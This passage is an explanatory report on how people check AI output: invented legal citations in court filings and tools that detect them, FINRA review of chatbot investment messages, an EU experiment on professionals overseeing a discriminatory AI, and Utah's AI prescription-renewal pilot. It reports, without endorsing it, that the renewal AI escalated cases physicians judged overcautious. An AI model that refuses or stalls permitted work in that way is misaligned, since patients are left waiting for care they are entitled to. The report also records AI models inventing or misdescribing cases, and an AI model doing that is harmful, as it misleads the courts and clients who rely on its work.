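Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The total of 2,334 comes from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

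The data Vaquill downloaded on 12 October 2026 included 1,492 American cases. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Most of the rest involved others such as judges and expert witnesses. The number of cases involving American lawyers rose from four in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

A case can be in the database without a court having punished anyone. Only 116 of the 587 lawyer cases are marked as leading to a professional sanction, and 158 record a payment, with a median of $3,000. The database also contains some errors. Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology centre, checked 117 entries labelled as American lawyers' cases and found that two involved people representing themselves and one was a duplicate.

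The problem may have peaked. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by late November, although that number will grow. He mainly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and thinks there are few cases, all things considered.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered free users between late 2023 and late 2025. About 25% of the citations from early versions were to cases that did not exist or had a different name from the one cited. The rate fell to 1.23% for a version of GPT-4o from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the rate may have fallen again.

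### Why the database gives no catch rate

Calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many AI drafts contained an error before a lawyer reviewed them, and nobody records that number. Also, nobody knows how many invented cases got past both lawyers and courts. Very different catch rates could therefore produce the same number of entries.

| Hypothetical drafts with an invented case | Share that lawyers catch | Drafts filed with the error | Share that courts notice | Database entries |
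|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 5,000 | 95% | 250 | 20% | 50 |

The number of lawyer cases seems low compared with the models' error rates. If 6.57% of citations are invented and the errors are independent, a draft with ten citations has about a 49% chance of including at least one invented citation. If thousands of American lawyers were filing such drafts unchecked, courts would probably have found far more than 361 cases in just over nine months. Most lawyers who use AI must either check its citations or get them elsewhere, but the database cannot show how many do each.

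The database also contains little about legal work outside court. If a lawyer sends a client an AI-drafted contract or letter of advice, a judge or opponent may never examine it, and the client may discover a mistake only years later, if at all.

### Lacey v. State Farm: two firms and no check

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in a federal court in California, two large teams of lawyers each failed to check the same document. In 2025 the parties disagreed about whether State Farm had to hand over certain documents. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired judge, as special master to settle such questions, and he asked for an extra brief.

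Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools, including Google's Gemini and two products made for lawyers, to produce an outline, which contained invented citations. He sent it to lawyers at K&L Gates, who worked its contents into the brief. They did not know it came from AI and did not ask. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

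About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner could not find those two and asked the lawyers about them. The same day, K&L Gates sent a revised brief that left out the two cases but kept other errors from the outline. Nobody mentioned AI, and Wilner learned of its use only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves under oath.

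In his order, which Plaintiff Magazine's *AI in the courts* reprints, Wilner called the lawyers' conduct reckless. He thought the revised brief was perhaps the worst part, because both firms had already had a chance to stop the errors. He threw out all the plaintiff's extra briefs on the question and refused to order State Farm to produce the documents. He also ordered the firms to pay about $31,100 towards the other side's costs and to tell their client what had happened, but did not punish any lawyer individually.

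The K&L Gates lawyers presumably took the outline for a colleague's finished research, while its author may have expected whoever wrote the brief to check it. Like nurses who double-check each other's drugs, each side had a reason to rely on the other's checking. Automation bias explains little here, since nobody opened the cited cases to compare them with the draft. A rule requiring the author to disclose AI use might have prompted a check. A rule requiring whoever files a brief to look up every case in it might have done so too, and would also catch human mistakes.

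The failure also harmed the client, who lost her chance to get the documents. Wilner wrote that he had found the brief's authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, and had almost included the false material in his own order.

Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a similar handover in Delaware, where a judge found three lawyers at fault for a 2025 brief that cited AI-invented authorities. One was the local counsel, who files documents for colleagues from elsewhere. He had received the brief at the last minute but accepted responsibility, and the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two.

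### When the errors come from the judge

Unlike Wilner, two federal judges issued orders containing AI errors, which they withdrew in July 2025. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a securities case that included false quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law in an order that named people who had nothing to do with the case.

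In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, the judges explained that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before their usual review. Lawyers in the cases noticed the errors, as opponents often do with each other's briefs. Wingate has since required a second clerk to review every draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached, so a skipped check is easy to see from the missing copies.

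### Corrections that leave errors in

In several cases from 2025 and 2026, lawyers were told about errors and then filed corrections that were also wrong. The reviewers of doctors' messages and circuit boards did not know which items were faulty, but these lawyers knew which were, or at least that something was wrong.

One lawyer who submitted a faulty filing chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Brinsa writes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The cases in the lawyer's filing were real, but the quotations were not. His correction removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm. The policy and training may well have prevented other errors, but the person most familiar with them still did not open the cited decisions.

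Other corrections failed in different ways:

- In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in Oregon, lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up. The case led to payments of about $110,000, the largest for American lawyers in Vaquill's count.
- Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them, as Masnick (2026) reports.
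- In *Lnu v. Blanche*, in June 2026, lawyers asked a federal appeals court for permission to correct a filing without disclosing that they had used AI. The court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

These examples do not show how often lawyers fail when they try to correct a filing, because successful corrections attract less attention. They do suggest that some lawyers treat a reported error as confined to one sentence, when it is a reason to check the whole document.

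Courts now reward honesty about such mistakes. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the most prominent appeals court ruling on the subject in early 2026, a lawyer filed a reply brief with invented citations and then gave evasive answers about it. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that the court fined her $2,500. The judges wrote that they would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. Lower penalties for admitting mistakes help courts get the truth sooner, but they also slightly weaken lawyers' incentive to check their filings.

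It is hard to tell whether penalties deter anyone, because the number of cases has grown but might have grown more without them. The Fifth Circuit (2026) complained in its order that the problem had grown despite news stories, training and warnings from judges. At that point Charlotin's database listed 239 cases involving American lawyers, and eight months later Vaquill counted more than twice as many.

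### Tools made for lawyers

Legal publishers sell research tools that search a database of real law and give the results to a language model, which writes an answer. Some publishers advertised these tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested three of the tools on more than 200 legal questions. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement.

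| Tool | Accurate answers | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | About 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | About 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | Less than 25% | About 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, often because it refused to answer or cited no proper source. These incomplete answers kept its hallucination rate down, so a buyer comparing only hallucination rates would have thought it as good as Lexis+ AI. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 on its own.

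The publishers have since updated these products, so the rates are out of date, but the problem persists. In April 2026 a lawyer admitted to another federal appeals court that he had used CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product. The court said the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted ...". Vaquill found that 30 to 40 of the American lawyer cases name a product sold to lawyers, and about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model. These counts don't show which kind of tool is safer, because nobody knows how many filings each tool helped to write, and 466 entries do not identify a tool.

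### Invented cases and misdescribed ones

The errors from these tools are often harder to spot than those in *Mata*. For example, Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current law, relying on *Casey*, a real Supreme Court decision that the Court overruled in 2022. To catch the error, a lawyer would have to check the case's later history as well as confirm that it exists.

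In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson divide citation errors into five types. A database lookup can find the first two, and the others require the text of the decision:

1. The case does not exist.
2. The name belongs to one case and the volume and page number to another.
3. The case is right, but the cited page does not support the point.
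4. The quotation does not appear in the case.
5. The case does not support the claim the lawyer makes about it.

The fifth type, a misdescribed case, may do the most damage because a judge who looks it up will find a real decision, probably on a related subject, whereas an invented case cannot be found. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that such a citation can pass both a quick skim and a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's tool for checking whether a case is still good law.

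The number of database entries may therefore be falling faster than the number of errors. If newer AI systems invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, lawyers and judges will find a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Automatic citation checkers

Software can do much of this checking before a lawyer signs the filing. It can confirm that a cited case exists with a simple lookup, then run a grounding check against the text of the decision to test whether the case supports the claim.

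Liu and colleagues tested both tasks on 1,300 short passages, most of them from real appeal briefs filed before ChatGPT. They inserted errors into half of the passages from briefs and added passages in which a model had misstated what a case decided. AI agents then searched the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, and marked suspected errors. The table gives recall for two of the agents on the passages reserved for testing.

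| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 94% |
| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | 53% | 4% |
| False quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misdescribed case | 83% | 66% |
| All errors | 84% | 63% |
| Precision | 41% | 76% |

The agents ran in different software, so the comparison isn't only between models. GPT-5 caught more errors, but about three in five of its flags counted as false alarms. Its precision would be lower on a typical brief, where errors are rarer. Some of the flags counted as false alarms were useful, though, because they caught more than ten real typos that the original lawyers had missed.

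The agents did badly on page numbers partly because free databases often leave them out. Cases missing from these databases also caused false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged 11% of them, GPT-5 flagged 25%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, flagged 66%. A lawyer with access to a paid legal database could clear most of these false alarms quickly.

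Models can miss citation errors even when they have the cited text. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page or decision. The models detected 93% to 100% of the errors when he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, but only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions when he changed only the page number, because they tended to accept any page on the right subject. A wrong page number is often a minor error, since the support may be a few pages away, but a model that accepts a page because it is on the right subject could accept a misdescribed case for the same reason.

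At the false alarm rates in Verma's results, Claude Opus 4.6 would wrongly flag about one citation in a brief with 30 sound ones, and GPT-4o would flag about ten. A lawyer can easily reread one case, but ten false alarms per brief may lead them to ignore the checker. However, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong page numbers, compared with 37% for Opus 4.6.

Models do better when they have the whole decision. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 short descriptions of decisions by New York's highest court. Gemini 3 Flash, the small model in its family, was right 97% of the time. Overall, the seven models accepted as supported 4% of the descriptions that contradicted the decision and 15% of those that added something the decision never mentioned. Not every such addition would mislead a court. For example, one description said that a driver had left the scene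 of an accident, while the decision gave only the number of the law he had broken.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since only eight descriptions fooled all seven. But a simple majority vote could make more mistakes than Gemini 3 Flash did alone, because at least four models were wrong on 158 descriptions (4.7%).

In *Lacey*, a basic lookup would have flagged the two cases that did not exist. Several other errors were false quotations, which a checker with access to the decisions would probably have caught. The lawyers would still have had to act on the warnings, and their revised brief suggests that they might have only deleted the flagged lines. A firm can guard against this by rechecking every citation from any source that has produced an invented case.

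### Filings without a lawyer

Most of the American cases in Charlotin's database involve people who had no lawyer to check their filings. They sign under the same rule as lawyers, but many don't know that AI can invent cases, and commercial databases may charge up to $100 for a search. An Ontario tribunal could expect a person without a lawyer to run a simple search because Canada has a free database covering all its courts, but American courts cannot expect the same.

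Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen filings automatically when they arrive, or before. A court could then ask the person who filed a doubtful citation for a copy of the decision. This request would do little harm if the citation were genuine, whereas if the court rejected the filing, someone could lose their case because a free database was incomplete. Screening would also spare opponents and judges the work of looking for cases that do not exist, but someone would still have to read the real cases.

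## Financial advice and lending: supervisors and a test of human oversight

In court, an opponent or a judge may catch a lawyer's mistake. A saver who gets bad advice from a broker has no such backup, so American rules require brokerage firms to supervise what they tell customers. A supervisor must approve most advertising before the public sees it, but a message to one client can go out without a supervisor reading it, and chatbots mostly write messages to one client. A European experiment on lending and hiring also gives reason to doubt how much an overseer adds, because professionals followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one.

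### What a supervisor must approve

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees American brokerage firms. Its main rule on customer messages, *2210. Communications with the Public*, sorts written messages by who receives them.

| Type of message | Recipients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | A registered principal approves it before use |
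| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | The firm supervises it under written procedures and may check it after sending |
| Institutional communication | Only institutions, such as governments and large pension plans | The firm's procedures decide whether review comes before or after use |

A registered principal is a supervisor who has qualified for the role, and the qualification must match the product. For example, FINRA does not let someone registered only to supervise mutual funds and variable annuities approve an advertisement for a business development company, which invests in smaller businesses. California's law on AI messages to patients does not require this kind of match.

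Some retail communications need no prior approval, including posts in online discussions and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. The firm supervises these the same way as correspondence. When a principal approves a communication, the firm must record the principal's name and the date.

Firms do not have to read all correspondence before it goes out. They must train staff in their procedures, document the training and check that staff follow the procedures. Their reviews must identify customer complaints, instructions, and messages on subjects that need closer attention.

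Software usually screens messages first. A typical system searches for listed words and phrases, such as "guaranteed return", and sends the matches to a supervisor, who also reads a random sample of the rest. This combines a very simple content classifier with retrospective review. The classifier can catch a forbidden promise but, like others that rely on wording, may miss a recommendation that is wrong only for a particular client.

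### How the rules apply to AI

FINRA said in Regulatory Notice 24-09 of June 2024 that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, whether a firm builds it, buys it or gets it as a feature of another product. The notice created no new requirements. It also said that firms should evaluate a tool before they deploy it and that, if they use generative AI to review correspondence, their policies should cover the model's reliability and accuracy.

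A month earlier, FINRA had said in answers to common questions that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI wrote them. It also said that a chatbot's messages may count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications, depending on their nature and on how many people receive them.

FINRA published its annual oversight report for 2026 on 9 December 2025. It was the first such report to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Its section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, repeats that the rules are technologically neutral. Goodwin's *FINRA's Annual Guidance Spotlights AI* (2026) notes that the report also emphasises continued human involvement. But Rule 2210 still determines whether a person must be involved before the customer reads a message.

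Counting recipients works well for a brochure but less well for a chatbot, which may write a different message to each of 10,000 clients. If each message is correspondence, a principal does not have to approve it in advance. If the chatbot gives 26 retail clients the same recommendation in the same words within a month, a principal should have approved the text first. FINRA's answer leaves open how similar two replies must be to count as one communication.

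Anthropic's policy has almost the opposite priorities. It requires prior review of personal investment recommendations but not of general information. Both approaches are reasonable, since an error in an advertisement can mislead thousands of people, while an error in personal advice affects one person but is harder for that person to recognise. A broker that uses Claude has to satisfy both. If it checks only a sample of the chatbot's recommendations afterwards, it could comply with Rule 2210 and still breach its contract with Anthropic.

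### A reply about retirement savings

Suppose a 56-year-old client has just left her job and asks her broker's chatbot whether to move the savings in her 401(k), a retirement account run through her employer, into the broker's growth fund. She would transfer the money to an individual retirement account (IRA) and buy the fund there. The review depends on what the chatbot sends and how many people receive it.

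| Reply | Type of message | Approval before use |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about how 401(k)s and IRAs work, sent to everyone who asks | Retail communication with no recommendation | Not required |
| "Yes, move it into the growth fund", written for her alone | Correspondence | Not required, unless the firm's own procedures say so |
| The same recommendation, sent to 40 clients in a month | Retail communication | Required; the firm must also file the text with FINRA within ten business days of first use |

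The second reply could do her the most harm, yet FINRA's rule lets the firm send it without approval. The firm must still comply with Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule that requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest, because the reply recommends an investment to a retail customer. FINRA confirms that the regulation also applies when an AI makes the recommendation.

The reply must also meet the content standards in Rule 2210. If the chatbot adds that the fund "should earn about 8% a year", it breaks the rule's ban on predicting performance. If it praises the fund's growth without mentioning that the fund can lose money, the message is not fair and balanced. A word search might catch the prediction, and a supervisor would probably notice both faults.

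If the chatbot left out the forecast and described the risks fairly, its reply could pass both the word search and a supervisor's quick reading. But because the client left her job after turning 55, she can usually withdraw money from her 401(k) without the 10% tax penalty for early withdrawals. After moving the money to an IRA, she would generally have to wait until she was 59½ to avoid the penalty. If she needed to withdraw $30,000 to live on next year, the move could cost her $3,000.

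To catch this, a reviewer needs to know her age, that she has left her job and when she will need the money. The reviewer also needs to see the reply in time, because someone who samples it a month later may find she has already moved her savings. A firm could reduce the risk by holding every reply that recommends moving a retirement account until a qualified person has read it. A content classifier suits that task because it only has to recognise the subject.

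### A proposal to relax prior approval

On 9 July 2026, FINRA (2026) asked for comments on a plan to modernise Rule 2210, citing changes in social media and advances in generative AI. The plan would replace the general requirement for a principal's prior approval with risk-based supervision, according to freewritings.law's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026). Each firm would decide which retail communications need approval before use. *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based* gives those involving complex products or paid social media personalities as examples. The comment period ended on 11 September.

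FINRA's reason is that prior approval is hard to carry out when AI produces a high volume of content. At three minutes each, approving 10,000 messages a month would take 500 hours, or about three full-time supervisors, which is substantial but not always prohibitive. Under the plan, those supervisors could spend longer on the riskiest messages, but the firm that profits from a sale would decide which of its messages are risky. Rule 2210 does not require firms to measure how many errors their principals catch, so it is hard to estimate how much protection customers would lose.

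The treatment of the 8% forecast may change too, because FINRA (2026) has a separate proposal on performance projections, which it partly amended on 30 June.

### Overseers of a fair and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, also by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, is a shorter peer-reviewed account.

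The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each did as many sums as possible in five minutes, which stood in for job performance. Each also played a game in which a loan of 100 points grew to 300, and decided how many to give back to the lender. On average they gave back 108.

The researchers then trained models to predict these results from facts about the applicants. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans.

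Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI. The others saw a grade for each applicant from either the fair or the discriminatory AI, with a breakdown showing how each characteristic had affected it. The researchers told them in advance which kind of AI they had and that they were free to ignore it. All the professionals earned more if the people they chose did well.

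They made little use of the grades. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated one only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. The fair AI had no more influence than the discriminatory one.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending: points repaid by the applicants they chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
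| Lending: points if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Hiring: correct sums by the applicants they chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Hiring: correct sums if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better than chance without AI, and having an AI did not help them. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's useful advice, rather than automation bias. However, the researchers trained the models on these same applicants, which may have inflated the results for following the AI.

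The table also shows that the discriminatory AI predicted better than the fair one, because gender and nationality carried some information about the results. This creates a conflict of interest, since a bank that judged its overseers only by repayments would reward them for following the discriminatory AI.

### What the overseers added

Before choosing, the professionals stated which characteristics they preferred in an applicant. On average, the Germans and Italians each preferred applicants of their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair AI, the discriminatory AI or no AI.

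That result eases the worry that accurate information from a fair AI could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. Suppose a manager hires a man unless a woman is at least two points better, and the woman's true score is 7 against the man's 6. With an accurate AI, the manager always picks the man, but without one, the manager might misjudge the scores as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. Gaudeul and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it.

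Without AI, the professionals as a whole tended to favour women and Germans, although the bankers among them showed no clear bias by gender or nationality. The fair AI removed the gender bias, but German professionals still chose fewer Italians. The discriminatory AI led professionals to choose even fewer Italians and more men. The peer-reviewed paper describes this effect on gender as a new bias against women, while the detailed results in the longer report describe a smaller bias against men overall, with a reversal among male professionals.

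Overseers can correct a biased system only if they reject its bad recommendations more often than its good ones. These professionals rejected advice from both systems at about the same rate. Llama Guard 4 similarly flagged both acceptable and forbidden legal requests.

They also had little insight into what they were doing. Although the researchers had told them how their AI worked, those with the discriminatory one rated it no less fair or accurate than the others rated theirs. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it than those who said they had not. A bank that surveyed its loan officers about their use of AI could therefore learn very little about their decisions.

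The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

### From graded applicants to written advice

This experiment tested decisions aided by algorithms, not generated advice. The professionals saw plus and minus signs in a table, whereas a supervisor checking a chatbot's reply reads fluent text that gives reasons. The professionals chose between two people instead of looking for mistakes in a draft, and the researchers planted no errors for them to find. They earned only about four to six euros for their choices, on tasks that only loosely resemble a job or a loan.

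The 55% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a supervisor would accept a chatbot's fund recommendation. The doctors in Pakistan had the opposite problem and did much worse when ChatGPT's advice was wrong. Reviewing fluent financial advice may be more like their task than like reviewing a table of grades.

The finding about warnings is more likely to carry over. The professionals knew that one AI discriminated but still gave its grades as much weight as the fair AI's, so a general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes may not help supervisors find those mistakes. The influence of personal and company preferences probably carries over too. A supervisor whose firm earns more from its own growth fund may be slow to question a draft that recommends that fund.

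EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A broker could, for example, compare how often each supervisor approves recommendations of the firm's own funds and of similar outside funds.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

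Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this mention.

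The Act treats two financial uses as high-risk. One is assessing people's creditworthiness or giving them a credit score, except to detect fraud. The other is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. Hiring is also on the list, so the Act covers real versions of both tasks in the experiment. Investment advice is not on the list, so a chatbot that tells a saver which fund to buy is not covered unless it also does one of the listed tasks.

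The rules for these systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July and delayed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. The new date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. High-risk AI built into products has until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*. EU data protection law already gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

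The experiment suggests that a lender could follow much of Article 14 and still have ineffective oversight. The professionals knew what their AI took into account, saw how it reached each grade and could overrule it at will. They still gave a discriminatory AI as much weight as a fair one. Article 14 also mentions over-reliance on AI advice but not under-reliance. Training that warned these professionals about automation bias might have made them ignore the fair AI even more.

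### The missing test for financial advice

There is no direct evidence on how often advisers or customers notice errors in AI-generated financial advice. The Joint Research Centre's experiment did not test this. The Which? tests recorded the chatbots' errors, but not whether savers would have noticed them.

The design of the study of AI-drafted replies to patients would fill the gap. Researchers could give brokerage supervisors drafts that included a forecast of returns, an outdated tax limit and a transfer that would trigger a penalty for the client. They could then count how many of each the supervisors corrected, and repeat the test with customers. The transfer would be the most informative, because software can look for forecasts and old limits but may not have the facts about the client needed to flag the transfer.

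## Removing human review in stages: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether a company can earn permission to stop having a person review each of its AI's medical decisions. Since January 2026, an AI system from the health company Doctronic has interviewed patients who want to renew a prescription and decided whether to recommend the renewal. In the first stage a physician must approve every renewal, but in the last stage physicians would check only a sample. In the first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with most of the AI's recommendations. The trial was too small to show that serious errors are rare, and after seven months it was still in the first stage.

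### How a renewal works

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals authorise prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive such rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, and it signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic in October 2025. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the programme on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms and is the signed version despite its title.

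Patients first prove their identity online and photograph their pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture, then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records. The AI asks the patient whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any blood tests that were due. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or sends the case to a physician. The patient pays $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

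The AI must escalate if the pharmacy record shows a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, the case falls outside the guidelines or the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI. A separate language model also checks every conversation for errors, and would continue to do so after physicians stopped reading every case.

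The programme covers about 190 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The AI cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists the excluded groups as controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion does not remove every drug for which laboratory results matter, since the programme covers the diabetes drug metformin, for which the memo describes recent kidney tests as relevant.

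### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, after the AI has issued it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Phase one is review before delivery, as in g-AMIE, and the later phases use retrospective review.

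Two published accounts differ from the agreement on these numbers. Dinsmore describes phase one as the first 250 renewals of each drug class, but the agreement counts 250 patients in total. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires physicians to review every decision in that phase. The drug list has at least nine classes, so a separate count for each would mean at least 2,250 reviewed cases before the AI could act alone.

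The agreement lists the measures Doctronic must report, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum scores. The state decides when the system is safe enough for the next phase. It set stricter terms for its second renewal programme, run by the company Legion and limited to psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with Legion's AI on more than 98% of the 250 requests in the first phase (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 in the second (at most nine).

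### The first five months

The state published Doctronic's first results in May 2026. The table converts the percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first physician agreed | 655 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only a second physician agreed | 43 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither physician agreed | 22 |
| AI escalated the case, and the physician thought this appropriate | 193 |
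| AI escalated the case, and the physician thought this overly cautious | 87 |

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases and often thought the renewal was fine, which raised the agreement rate to 97%.

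The second review could only raise the figure, because no second physician checked the renewals that the first had approved. If a renewal had needed both physicians' agreement, the figure could not have exceeded 91%. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's pass mark, although Legion's narrower range of drugs may make agreement easier.

Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget gives the number of cases behind these percentages. The results probably come from at most the 250 patients in phase one, though some renewed several drugs. If the AI had recommended 100 renewals, the 91% would be compatible with a true agreement rate of about 84% to 95%.

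Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a wait, but some of the extra approvals might be wrong. The state wrote that it was in no rush to reduce overcaution. The agreement does not require Doctronic to restart the count of 250 after such a change, so a system could enter phase two based on the results of a more cautious version.

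### Why agreement is not proof of safety

The reviewing physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the interview left out something important, they would usually miss it too.

Suppose a patient takes metformin, and a hospital blood test last month showed that her kidneys were failing, which can make the drug dangerous. She does not know the result, and the pharmacy database still lists her prescription as active. When the AI asks about her health, she says nothing has changed, and it recommends renewal. A physician who reads the same interview agrees, and the case counts in the AI's favour. Her full medical record would have shown the test. The state's memo lists other facts that may appear in a medical record but not in a pharmacy database, including a recent pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop a drug.

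Physicians may also agree because they read too quickly. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed about two thirds of the errors planted in AI-drafted replies. If 30 of every 1,000 recommended renewals were wrong and reviewers noticed a third of those, they would reject ten. The agreement rate would be 99%, and 20 wrong renewals would be counted as successes.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary cases. But doctors mostly disagree over borderline decisions, such as whether a six-month-old blood test is recent enough. An AI could disagree with doctors no more often than they disagree with each other and still occasionally make a dangerous mistake that few doctors would make.

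The seriousness of the disagreements is therefore more informative than their number. After about three months, Doctronic had rated every reported disagreement from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But the agreement only requires Doctronic to report harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who has a bad reaction may go to a hospital that doesn't know about the programme.

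### How many cases would be enough

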